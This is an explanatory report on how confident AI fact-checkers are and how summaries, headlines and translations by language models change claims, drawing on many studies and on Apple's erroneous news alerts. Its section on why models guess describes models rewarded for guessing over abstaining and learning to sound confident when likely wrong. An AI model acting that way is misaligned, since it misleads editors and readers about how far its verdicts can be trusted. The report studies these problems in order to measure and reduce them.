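Software can also read confidence from inside the model. A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, so an operator can compare the probability of "true" with that of "false". One version, P(True), shows the model its own answer and asks whether it is correct:

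P(True) = probability of "yes" ÷ (probability of "yes" + probability of "no")

This takes one short extra request, but the operator needs access to the token probabilities, which a public chatbot doesn't normally display.

Wang and colleagues combine token probabilities with a test of the model's reasoning in a method they call Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency (PCC). Its certainty score is the gap between the total probability of tokens that mean "true" and the total for tokens that mean "false". For the consistency score, the model writes several explanations on the assumption that the claim is true and several more on the assumption that it is false. Another program estimates how strongly each pair contradicts each other:

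consistency = 1 − average contradiction between the two sets of explanations

Suppose a model has to explain the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia, once assuming it is true and once assuming it is false. If the model has learned the answer well, both explanations will mention Canberra, so they will agree. Otherwise, it will tend to argue for whichever side it was given. PCC combines the two scores harmonically, so a low value for either lowers the result.

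PCC reduced the ECE from 23.5 to 12.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the scientific claims, and from 39.4 to 20.8 for GPT-4o mini on HoVER. These are big improvements, but a score that is off by 13 to 21 points on average is still too inaccurate to print beside a verdict. PCC also oddly sets certainty to its maximum whenever the two most likely tokens give the same verdict. If the model puts 30% on "False", 25% on "false", 24% on "True" and 21% on "true", the totals are 55% for false and 45% for true, but PCC scores the verdict as fully certain. PCC also takes a lot of computation, since the model has to write several explanations for each claim and the other program has to compare every pair.

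### From a score to a decision

A threshold turns confidence into action. The system publishes verdicts above it, and either abstains on the rest or refers them to a person. Two numbers describe the result:

coverage = verdicts given ÷ all claims

selective accuracy = right verdicts ÷ verdicts given

If the checker in the worked example publishes only its "95%" verdicts, its coverage is 75% and its selective accuracy is 80%. An editor who believes the label will expect seven or eight errors among the 150 published verdicts, but there are 30. The 50 claims referred to a human reviewer contain only 20 of the checker's 50 errors, so even a perfect reviewer would leave the other 30 in print. Raising the threshold wouldn't help, because this checker never gives a confidence above 95%. An editor can know the error rate above a threshold only by measuring it on claims with known answers.

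Where to put the threshold depends on how much harm a wrong verdict does. Give a right verdict 1 point and an abstention 0, and let a wrong verdict cost L points. Publishing a verdict with probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p)L on average, which is more than nothing only if

p > L ÷ (1 + L)

The threshold is 75% if an error does three times as much harm as a right verdict does good, and 95% if it does 19 times as much. In the second case, the 150 published verdicts in the example score 120 − 30 × 19 = −450, so the newsroom would have done better to publish none of them.

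Rescaling the scores is an obvious repair. A developer tests the system on claims with known answers, finds that verdicts scored at 95% were right 80% of the time, and adjusts all later scores to match. Abbasli and colleagues tested two standard methods, temperature scaling and Platt scaling, and both often lowered the ECE considerably. As in the table above, neither method changes how the verdicts rank by confidence, so they don't help with choosing which ones to refer.

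The claims used for rescaling also need to resemble the ones the system will check. In the earlier comparison, the same checker's "true" verdicts were almost always right in a newsroom but mostly wrong in a fact-checkers' archive, so no single confidence figure for "true" could be calibrated in both. A newsroom that buys a tool calibrated on published fact-checks will therefore have to recalibrate it on claims from its own stories.

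A threshold can also determine how much a system searches for evidence. With PCC, the system answers from memory when both scores are high, runs a targeted search when only one is high, and searches repeatedly when both are low. Using GPT-4o, this approach achieved an F1 score of 0.76 on the false claims in HoVER, compared with 0.68 for the best of four rival systems.

Skipping the search is dangerous for news. A model may give last year's unemployment figure with complete certainty and consistency after the statistical office has published a new one. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) found a related problem in medicine, using the stated confidence of five large models from Chinese developers. On an easier set of questions, Qwen3.7-Plus had an AUROC of 0.87. On specialist questions, the five models ranged from 0.41 to 0.61, so a system that searched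 only when confidence was low would often have skipped the search for questions it got wrong. The test used only 200 questions from each set, but it suggests that newsrooms should search even when the model is confident, and search more when it isn't.

The model can also decide when to abstain. Yang (2026), in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, gave GPT-5.4 search tools and let it answer "uncertain". It did so on six of 95 claims and was right on 97.8% of the other 89, making two errors. GPT-5.4 with ordinary web search and no option to abstain also made two errors, but it gave verdicts on all 95 claims, so abstaining did not reduce the number of errors overall.

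The ordinary search system also had the better Brier score, at 0.021 against 0.039. Nearly all of that gap comes from the scoring, which treats "uncertain" as a probability of 50% and so gives it a penalty of 0.25 whether the claim is true or false. The claims were probably too easy to show how much abstaining can help, since GPT-5.4 got 96.8% right without any tools.

### Why models guess

In the best-known explanation for hallucinations, or confident falsehoods, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue that models produce them because training and testing both favour guessing over admitting doubt (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025).

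Kalai and colleagues begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't. If a person's birthday never appears in the training data, the model has no way to tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a pretrained model's rate of false statements about arbitrary facts is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Local news is full of such facts, like a councillor's age or the vote on a planning application.

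Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage it. Suppose two models take a test of 1,000 true-or-false claims, and each can work out 700. One abstains on the other 300 and scores 70%. The other guesses, gets about 150 of them right, and scores about 85%, but an accuracy table does not show its roughly 150 wrong verdicts. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. Developers choose between versions of a model partly by such scores, so they may choose one that guesses over one that abstains.

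*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the argument published in Nature, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o differed in the same way in the multilingual test by Saju and colleagues. On those results, GPT-4o is the better choice for anyone who thinks a wrong verdict does more than about one and a half times as much harm as a right one does good.

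Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for errors in the question itself. The instructions might say that a wrong answer loses three points, so the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. A good model should then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. They also tested a remedy for hallucination on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. All four gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the remedy.

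Changing how benchmarks are scored may not change how models are trained. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) accepts that benchmarks favour guessing, but points out that new scoring rules affect training directly only where developers also train on the benchmark. Human preferences may be a separate cause of overconfidence. Developers train chatbots on people's ratings of answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. A model could therefore learn to sound confident when it is likely to be wrong, even if every benchmark gave credit for abstaining.

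Others have argued that no scoring rule can remove hallucinations. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a mathematical proof that no language model can be free of them on all possible inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system could use a database to answer a fixed list of questions and say "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would never hallucinate, but it would be nearly useless for news. The example settles the question in principle but doesn't show how much abstention a newsroom would have to accept.

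Some evidence suggests that better incentives work. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a moderate reward in training for saying "I don't know". Wrong answers fell significantly without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. A newsroom usually can't retrain a commercial model, but it can write its instructions. *I-CALM* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and studies the effect of stating the rewards for answering and abstaining in the prompt.

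### Five models, 997 claims and few doubts

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) examines how confident current models say they are when they check fresh claims. Lenz, which sells fact-checking, ran the study with co-authors from Bocconi University and the American College of Sofia. They gave 1,000 claims that users had submitted since May 2026 to Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research and Grok 4.5, all with web search. For each claim, the models had to choose one of five labels from "True" to "False" and rate their certainty from 1 to 10.

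All five models gave usable answers on 997 claims, and they agreed unanimously on 37% of these. Most of the disagreements were small, such as "True" against "Mostly True", but on 23% of the claims the furthest verdicts were at least two steps apart. On 34 claims, one model answered "True" and another "False". Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.77 for the verdicts. By a common rule of thumb, that is good enough only for tentative conclusions. Some of the disagreement comes from the task, since people who labelled claims for the AVeriTeC collection also agreed only moderately.

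The models rated their confidence at 9 or 10 for 76% of their answers, and the average was 9.0. Gemini gave a 9 or 10 to 96% of its answers and the lowest possible score to 24 of them, with almost nothing in between. Claude Fable 5 used more of the scale and averaged 8.2, although Claude Opus 4.8 replaced it on most of the 145 claims where Fable returned no valid answer. The models agreed much less on confidence than on verdicts, with an alpha of 0.44 for confidence, so an 8 from one model can't be treated as equal to an 8 from another.

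The study has no correct answers to score against, so it can't measure calibration directly. But if each claim has exactly one right label, disagreements between answers show a minimum number of errors. Even if the most common label was always right, 1,130 of the 4,985 answers were wrong, so average accuracy was at most 77%. If a confidence of 9 out of 10 means 90%, which the models were never told, they were overconfident by at least 13 points. That conclusion also depends on counting near misses as errors. If a label one step away from the right one also counts as right, the disagreements prove only 109 errors, about 2% of the answers.

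The scores were more useful in combination. The models' verdicts were two or more steps apart on only 3% of the 451 claims where all five models gave at least a 9, compared with 54% of the claims where at least one gave a 6 or lower. A newsroom could ask several models and send a claim to a person if any of them gives a low score, although five models can also make the same mistake.

Two features of the study favour a pessimistic conclusion. Lenz has a commercial interest in showing that a single chatbot is not enough. It also gave the models no way to abstain, arguing that users can't act on an abstention. Kalai and colleagues criticise this kind of testing. A model that would have declined to judge a claim had to pick a label and could express its doubt only in the score.

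### Small models and large ones

In *Scaling Truth*, Qazi, Khan and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 5,000 claims in 47 languages, scoring the answers against verdicts from 174 fact-checking organisations. The smaller models were confident but less accurate, and the larger models were more accurate but less confident. The gaps in performance were widest for languages other than English and for claims from the Global South. Newsrooms with little money tend to use small models, so misplaced confidence may be greatest in the newsrooms least able to catch errors.

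*Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026), a later study, is more encouraging about small models. Five models judged their own answers to general, academic and medical questions, and their confidence was calculated from token probabilities. On the medical questions, GPT-4.1 was right about 45% of the time and Ministral 3B about 20%. Yet Ministral's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.74 compared with 0.67 for GPT-4.1, using the best method for each. Ministral's AUROC was also higher on the academic questions, while GPT-4.1's was higher on the general ones.

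The two findings are compatible. Qazi and colleagues found that small models were too confident for their accuracy, while Kapikiran and colleagues measured whether confidence was higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A model can be far too confident overall and still be less confident when it is wrong, and rescaling can correct the overconfidence. A small newsroom may therefore be able to get useful warnings from a cheap model's token probabilities, though this study did not test news claims. The newsroom would still have to refer many claims to people, because a model that is right 20% of the time produces few verdicts worth publishing.

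### What "likely" means

Most readers never see a confidence score, so they judge how sure the system is from words such as "likely", "possibly" or "I think". Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, checked whether 13 models used such words consistently. They sampled extra answers to each question and defined the model's internal confidence in a sentence as the share of those answers that did not contradict it. They then averaged this confidence for each hedging word on 11 sets of questions.

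Within one set of questions, the words' meanings were fairly stable. For GPT-5, the average internal confidence for a word differed by 0.11 from that of new sentences containing it. When Liu and Cohan applied the averages from one set to another, the difference grew to 0.26. Someone who had learned what "likely" meant in GPT-5's answers about one subject could be off by 26 points on another.

Most models kept their words in roughly the same order of strength across subjects, but much of that consistency came from sentences with no hedge. Without those sentences, the rank correlation for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.39. A reader can therefore learn something from whether a chatbot hedges, but not much from whether it writes "probably" or "possibly". Even whether it hedges reflects the model's consistency, which doesn't guarantee truth, and this signal can be lost if another model later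 summarises the answer.

### Underconfidence and forecasting contests

Some recent models are underconfident. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models to name a text's author and state their confidence in the answer. On public texts, Claude Fable 5.2's stated confidence averaged 17%, but it was right 27% of the time. For the quarter of its answers with a stated confidence of 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was overconfident on the same task. It had the highest average confidence of the five models but named the right author for only about 5% of one large set of peer reviews.

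Naming an author is very different from checking a claim, because there are countless possible answers and a low starting confidence is reasonable. The result still shows that language models are not inherently overconfident. Underconfidence is also a problem, because an editor who accepted only answers with a stated confidence of 90% would reject many correct ones. But it is less serious than DeepSeek's problem, and Fable's scores separated good answers from bad ones well enough that rescaling should help.

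Forecasting contests, such as those on the website Metaculus, directly reward good probabilities. People and AI systems estimate the probability of a future event, and their scores depend on both the estimate and the outcome.

A bot entered in a forecasting contest is built to produce probabilities, and its developer learns within months which forecasts were wrong. A chatbot that rates its own verdict from 1 to 10 hasn't been tuned with that kind of feedback on the newsroom's claims. A newsroom can get some of the same feedback by recording the confidence of every verdict and having people check a random sample, including high-confidence ones.

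## Testing the rewriting: how summaries and translations change a claim

Before anyone reads a correct verdict or a carefully worded report, a model often shortens it for an alert, turns it into a headline or translates it. Models rarely invent events when they summarise a text they are given, but they often change how sure a statement sounds, who is making it, or whom it covers.

### Six kinds of change

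The sentences in this table are fictional.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lost hedge | Unemployment may have fallen by 3%. | Unemployment fell by 3%. |
| Lost attribution | The minister said the scheme had created jobs. | The scheme created jobs. |
| Dropped condition or date | Unemployment will fall this year if exports recover. | Unemployment will fall this year. |
| Widened scope | Unemployment fell among under-25s in two cities. | Unemployment fell among under-25s. |
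| Changed number | The unemployment rate fell from 5.00% to 4.85%. | The unemployment rate fell by 3 percentage points. |
| Invented detail | The minister welcomed the figures. | The minister told parliament the figures were welcome. |

Software that flags names and numbers that appear in a rewrite but not in its source would catch the changed number and perhaps the invented detail. It would probably miss the other four changes, because they mostly delete words. Summarizing also requires deleting words, so a model has to identify which words are essential to the claim.

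### From "may" to "is"

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how the certainty of English text shifts when AI models rewrite it. They asked five small and mid-sized models to paraphrase 397 findings from scientific papers or rewrite them as a New York Times journalist would. They also asked the models to paraphrase 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports or simplify them for a patient.

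Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, then compared each original with its rewrite. It saw them only as "Text A" and "Text B", and had to choose which one stated its main finding more confidently, either clearly or slightly, or answer that there was no clear difference. It judged every pair in both orders, and the researchers counted a pair as a tie if the two judgments pointed in opposite directions. Their main measure is the share of pairs with any difference:

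certainty distortion = pairs in which one text sounds surer ÷ all pairs

Distortion was lowest for the X-ray sentences, at 12.5% to 38.3% depending on the model and task. It was 37.5% to 64% when the models paraphrased scientific findings, and 44.3% to 75.3% when they rewrote them as news. Belem and colleagues also ran the news task on larger versions of three of the models:

| Model | Any shift | Surer than the source | Less sure |
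|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 49.6% | 25.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (larger) | 55.7% | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75.3% | 48.6% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (larger) | 69.5% | 49.9% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 44.3% | 23.2% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.4 (larger) | 46.1% | 15.1% | 31.0% |

Most of the five original models made statements more certain 1.5 to 2 times as often as they made them less certain. But the full-sized GPT-5.4 weakened news claims twice as often as it strengthened them. An editor who assumes that every model exaggerates would look for the wrong error in GPT-5.4's output.

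Models strengthened hedged statements most often. Of the scientific findings originally worded with the least certainty, every model except GPT-5.4 nano made between half and three-quarters sound more certain. In one paraphrase of a finding that the happiness of having a child "may be" strongest the first time, Gemini changed "may be" to "is".

These rates include slight shifts that many readers would not notice. If we count only the pairs in which one text clearly expressed more certainty, the rate for news rewriting falls to between 4.3% and 15.6%. Four of the five models still strengthened claims more often than they weakened them. For a newsroom, the lower range is probably the better guide to how often a rewrite would mislead someone. At 100 rewrites a day, it still means about 4 to 16 clear shifts.

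People also disagree about how sure a sentence sounds. When 129 volunteers judged 240 of the pairs, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was only about 0.25, far below the 0.77 for the five models' verdicts on the Lenz claims. GPT-5.4 mini matched the volunteers' average opinion better than a typical volunteer did, with a rank correlation of 0.47 against 0.34. It is therefore reasonable to use it to compare models over hundreds of pairs, but its judgment of a single pair is unreliable.

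Belem and colleagues applied the same measure to journalists' published sentences about the same findings and found that 23.9% also shifted the level of certainty. Every model they tested had a higher rate, but the comparison is imprecise because the journalists, unlike the models, had not been given one sentence to rewrite, and some may have learned more about the finding from an interview.

Shortening explains part of the problem, since hedges take up words. But even when news rewrites were within one word of the original's length, several models still made the claim sound more certain in 45% to 55% of cases. The researchers also tested whether models strengthen the claims they agree with, and found no meaningful link. It also remains possible that models learned the habits of science journalism, such as writing that researchers "discover" things, or that training on human ratings rewarded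 decisive prose.

Instructions reduced distortion, but not enough. The researchers told the models to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate, and to preserve the degree of certainty. With all three instructions, average distortion fell from 64.3% to 41.9% in news rewriting and from 50.6% to 40.1% in paraphrasing. The instruction about certainty roughly balanced upward and downward shifts, so a newsroom that measured only the average shift would conclude that it had solved the problem, even though about 40% of its rewrites still differed from their sources.

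A claim in a news pipeline may be rewritten several times, from agency report to article to summary to alert. Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output five times. For scientific findings, nearly all the distortion came with the first rewrite. For X-ray sentences it kept growing, and the share that Claude Haiku 4.5 had made more certain rose from 20% after one rewrite to 40% after five. The share would have reached 67% if every rewrite had independently strengthened a fifth of the remaining sentences. In one chain, fluid that "could be" around the lungs became fluid that "may be present", and finally fluid that was present. An editor who compared each version only with the previous one might have approved every change.

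### Wider claims than the study made

A summary can keep every hedge and still exaggerate by applying a result to more people than the researchers studied. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, looked for this in 4,900 summaries by ten models. They counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category of people without saying how many it applied to ("parental warmth is protective"), used the present tense for a result, or recommended an action.

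Across all the models, the odds of a broad conclusion were twice as high in a summary as in the original abstract, but individual models varied widely around that average. Of 100 original medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. The table shows how many of the summaries did, first when the prompt only requested a summary and then when it also told the model to avoid inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
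|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made three of these four models worse. But Belem and colleagues found that instructions reduced certainty shifts, so a newsroom can't assume that a prompt that fixes one kind of change will fix another. The two studies also found different effects of temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each word is. At temperature zero, Peters and Chin-Yee found 76% lower odds of a broad conclusion, whereas Belem and colleagues found more certainty distortion, mostly toward greater certainty. The only safe course is for a newsroom to test the exact model, prompt and settings it will use.

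Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with short expert summaries of the same medical articles from NEJM Journal Watch. The expert summaries were not significantly broader than the articles themselves, but the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. This comparison included several versions of ChatGPT and DeepSeek but no Claude model. In the main test, none of the three Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts.

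The measure is strict for journalism, where headlines conventionally use the present tense and "Exercise helps patients with depression" may be a fair headline for a large trial. Peters and Chin-Yee checked only whether the source had made the broader claim, not whether it was true. An editor should worry far more about a rewrite that drops the population studied ("in mice", "in men over 60") or adds a recommendation than about one that changes the tense.

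Sometimes the overstatement is already in the text that the model receives. Many research articles are behind paywalls, so a model may see only the abstract. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had an open model from OpenAI rate the strength of the main claim in the abstract, discussion and conclusions of more than 14,000 articles from eight journals, on a scale from 1 to 10. In the six journals outside the humanities and social sciences, the claim was weakest in the discussion. A faithful summary of one of those abstracts could therefore leave the reader more confident in the result than the full article would. Thelwall relied on one model's ratings and one publisher's journals, but there is a simple remedy, which is to give the model the whole article or state that the summary rests on the abstract.

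### Who said it

Attribution matters more in news than in most other writing, because much of what journalists report is other people's claims. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, tested how AI tools handle attribution in a task an investigative reporter might set. They collected 300 documents about the attempted US ban on TikTok: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers. They then put five questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from uploaded documents and cites passages in them. The questions ranged from the main arguments for a ban to specific testimony in named court cases.

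Each tool answered every question using 10 documents and again using 100. Gemini and NotebookLM also answered using all 300, which exceeded ChatGPT's upload limit. One of the researchers then checked the 40 responses sentence by sentence.

| Tool | Responses | With at least one hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 10 | 4 (40%) |
| Gemini | 15 | 6 (40%) |
| NotebookLM | 15 | 2 (13%) |
| All | 40 | 12 (30%) |

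The tools seldom invented people or figures, although a few responses contained fabricated quotations. More often they confidently added descriptions that the documents did not support, such as saying that an article was "written for a general audience". They also dropped attributions, which turned a senator's opinion at a hearing into a plain statement about the dangers of TikTok. In one of the worst cases, ChatGPT presented the proposed ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, which the document it cited did not mention.

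Hagar and colleagues give journalists sound advice to check interpretation and attribution as carefully as names and numbers, but their ranking of the tools is less secure. If all three were equally reliable, chance would still produce a gap this large between NotebookLM and the other two about 15% of the time. Citations may well have helped NotebookLM, but it also differs from the others in how it finds and processes documents. The products date from the summer of 2025, and one annotator read 40 answers on one subject, so the study is much better evidence of what kinds of error occur than of how often they occur.

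### Browser summaries: mostly accurate, seldom flawless

The best evidence in favour of AI summaries comes from a much larger test of products that people use. Chrome, Edge and Perplexity's Comet can all summarise the page a reader has open. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) collected summaries from all three browsers for 13,777 political articles from 15 American outlets, ranging from MSNBC to Fox News.

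To measure accuracy, GPT-5.5 first split each summary into sentences that made sense on their own, keeping any hedges and attributions. It then compared each sentence with the article and labelled it supported, contradicted or unverifiable. A sentence counted as supported only if the article backed every fact in it. The model's labels matched human ones for 94% of a sample of 880 sentences.

On average, the article supported 82.8% of the sentences in a summary and contradicted only 2.5%. The remaining 14.7% were unverifiable. Edge had the highest share of supported sentences (88.3%), followed by Comet (83.4%) and Chrome (76.6%). Accuracy hardly varied between left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, and it stayed between about 81% and 86% across 19 topics.

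The human check also shows that many of the faults were mild. An annotator found 163 sentences in the sample that the article did not fully support:

| What was wrong | Sentences out of 880 |
|---|---|
| Wrong attribution | 51 |
| Overstatement or over-interpretation | 37 |
| Inaccurate wording | 27 |
| Added context that was true | 19 |
| Information from elsewhere on the page | 19 |
| Made-up claim | 9 |
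| Correction of the article's own mistake | 1 |

True context, other text from the page and the correction would not mislead a reader. Excluding these, about 14% of the sentences had a real fault, and 1% contained something made up. Like Hagar and colleagues, Xia and colleagues found that wrong attribution was a bigger problem than invention. It often arose when a summary merged two speakers. In one article, a single campaigner predicted that around 200 immigration agents would carry out raids before dawn, but the summary attributed the prediction to local officials as well.

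The summaries were also clearer than the original for 80.3% of the articles that were hard to follow, and they removed all clickbait and sensationalism from 86.6% of the few that used either. The browsers toned down anger in 56.1% of the angry articles and added it to only 2.3% of the others. Someone who would otherwise read only a sensational headline could well get a more honest version of the story from such a summary.

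A reader sees a whole summary, however, and the summaries in the sample averaged nearly ten sentences. Every sentence was supported in 42.1% of Comet's summaries, 25.3% of Edge's and 12.1% of Chrome's. The nine made-up claims were in nine different summaries, so one summary in ten contained one. An average of 83% is good enough for deciding whether to open an article but too low for quoting the summary without checking.

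Like Der Spiegel's prototype, this method grades only the sentences that are present, so it misses omissions. A summary could leave out an article's most important warning and still score 100%. Xia and colleagues found milder cases in summaries that sounded more negative or fearful than their articles. The usual cause was selection. The summaries moved criticism forward, weakened hedges and dropped mitigating context.

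*Event-based evaluation of abstractive news summarization* (You, Touileb and colleagues, 2025) used software to list the types of event, such as an arrest or an election, in 33 Norwegian news articles and their summaries. For each of six openly available models, at least 93% of the event types in its summaries also appeared in the articles, compared with 91% for summaries by people. The models were therefore no more likely than people to add a type of event that wasn't in the article. But they included only 44% to 85% of the event types that the human writers had chosen. The human choice isn't the only reasonable one, and the models were small, so the result mainly shows that accuracy and the choice of what to include need separate tests.

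Stronger models still summarize less faithfully than careful human writers. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, without knowing who had written which. The human summaries scored higher on faithfulness and on how much useful information they contained, while GPT-5.4 and Claude scored higher on coherence. An editor therefore can't judge how reliable a summary is by how smoothly it reads.

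### Apple's news alerts

When a model condenses a headline and nobody checks the result, it can introduce a false claim, as Apple's news summaries did. In late 2024, owners of the newest iPhones could turn on a feature that condensed their notifications into a few words, shown under the news organisation's own logo. In December, some BBC readers received a false alert that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. The BBC had not reported this.

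The software developer Willison (2024) noted that Apple's summary feature had also turned a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, into "Netanyahu arrested". According to Straight Arrow News' *Apple pulling new AI news summary feature after series of false headlines*, summaries of other BBC alerts falsely stated that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay and named the winner of the world darts championship before play began. In January, a summary of a Washington Post alert falsely stated that Pete Hegseth had been fired.

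The "Netanyahu arrested" error is an extreme case of dropping a condition. A warrant permits an arrest if the police can reach the person, but the summary reported an arrest. Willison understood that the feature ran on the phone, using a small model of about three billion parameters, which left little capacity for such distinctions.

The BBC complained in December about errors in Apple's AI-generated news alerts. According to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, Apple did not respond until January, when it promised an update to make clear that AI had written the summaries. Critics replied that a label would not correct false alerts. Later that month, Apple switched the feature off for all news and entertainment apps. For other apps, it put the summaries in italics. Apple also warned of possible mistakes and let users turn the summaries off from the lock screen,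 according to The Decoder's *Apple pauses AI-generated news summaries after serious accuracy issues surface*.

Apple brought back news summaries in July 2025 in a test version of iOS 26. Users now had to opt in, and saw a warning in red that read "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information." Only the news and entertainment category had such a warning, according to AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26*. Apple also added a way to report a bad summary, as described in 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*.

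The warning is honest, and letting readers opt in is better than turning the feature on by default. But people read alerts because they don't have time to open the article, so few are likely to verify one. A publisher also has no say in whether a reader turns on the feature that rewrites its headlines. Apple could have shown that the new version was safer by publishing how often its summaries contradict the original headlines, which would be simple to measure on a sample.

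### What translation adds

A model can keep the source's wording when it summarizes but has to replace every word when it translates, and languages mark doubt and reported speech differently.

French newspapers use the conditional for unconfirmed reports. "Le chômage aurait baissé de 3 %" means unemployment has reportedly fallen by 3%. A word-for-word translation gives "unemployment would have fallen by 3%", which suggests it did not fall. Translating the English back into French as a check can miss the error, because "would have fallen" may become "aurait baissé" again.

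German can mark reported speech with the verb alone. After "Der Minister sagte, die Arbeitslosigkeit sei gesunken", the next sentence might be "Sie liege nun bei 4,85 Prozent". A German reader knows from the form "liege" that this is still the minister's claim. The English translation "It is now 4.85%" presents it as the newsroom's own. A faithful translation has to add words such as "he said", and a check that only looks for additions would flag them.

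Errors can also build up when one translation becomes the source for another. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) describes an experiment in which models repeatedly translated a text through other languages, and small changes in phrasing, meaning and factual detail accumulated. How far the text drifted depended on how similar the intermediate languages were to the original and how common they were in the models' training data. Adding more languages or models often increased the drift.

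Translating a report once is less risky than these chains. But a broadcaster may take an agency report already translated into English, summarise it, and translate the summary into a dozen other languages. The broadcaster can shorten the chain by translating the original report directly into each language, then summarising it in that language.

That order works less well when a model writes poorly in the target language. Liu and colleagues compared summaries in 24 languages and found that factual accuracy varied broadly with how much text and other resources each language had. As with verdicts, a good result in English is therefore a poor guide to results in other languages.

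These results are only indirect evidence about news translation. The chain experiment tested repeated translation, Liu and colleagues tested summaries, and Belem and colleagues measured certainty only in English. None of them measured how often a single translation of a news report turns "may have" into "did" or leaves out who made the claim. A multilingual newsroom would have to measure that on its own copy.

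### A blind test of certainty

A newsroom can use readers and a spreadsheet to measure how often rewriting changes the certainty of a claim. It takes a sample of claims from its own sources and compares each with the matching claim in the summary, headline or translation. The sample should include extra hedged claims because models change them most, but the newsroom should report those results separately so they don't inflate the overall rate.

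Each rater sees the two texts side by side, labelled A and B in random order, with logos, bylines and formatting removed. The rater scores how certain each text sounds, from 0 (a pure guess) to 100 (an established fact). The question is how sure the text sounds and not whether the claim is true. For translations, raters must read both languages well. When all the scores are in, the newsroom reveals which text was the source:

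shift = average score of the output − average score of the source

It then reports two figures, the mean shift over all the pairs and the share of pairs with a large shift in either direction. Twenty points is a reasonable starting definition of "large". Both figures are necessary, as three imaginary systems show, each tested on 100 pairs:

| System | Shifts | Mean shift | Large shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
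| A | +5 on every pair | +5 | 0% |
| B | +30 on 20 pairs, −30 on 20, none on 60 | 0 | 40% |
| C | +50 on 10 pairs, none on 90 | +5 | 10% |

System B has a perfect mean but is the least faithful of the three. It resembles the models in the study by Belem and colleagues after those models were told to preserve certainty. Systems A and C have the same mean, but hardly anyone would notice A's changes, while C presents one guess in ten almost as fact.

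Because people disagree so much about certainty, a few raters are not enough. Suppose one rater's estimate of a shift typically misses the true value by 25 points. With five raters per pair, about 7% of perfectly faithful rewrites would appear to have a large shift by chance. With 15 raters, that falls to about 0.2%. If a newsroom can't find 15, it can include pairs that an editor has reworded to keep the same certainty, and count how many the raters mark as large shifts. Summaries by its own journalists are another useful comparison, since people shift certainty too.

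When there are thousands of pairs, a model can score them, provided it scores each pair in both orders. In the news task, GPT-5.4 mini gave conflicting answers for 10% to 18% of pairs when the order changed. The newsroom should also compare the model's scores with its human raters' scores before relying on the model.

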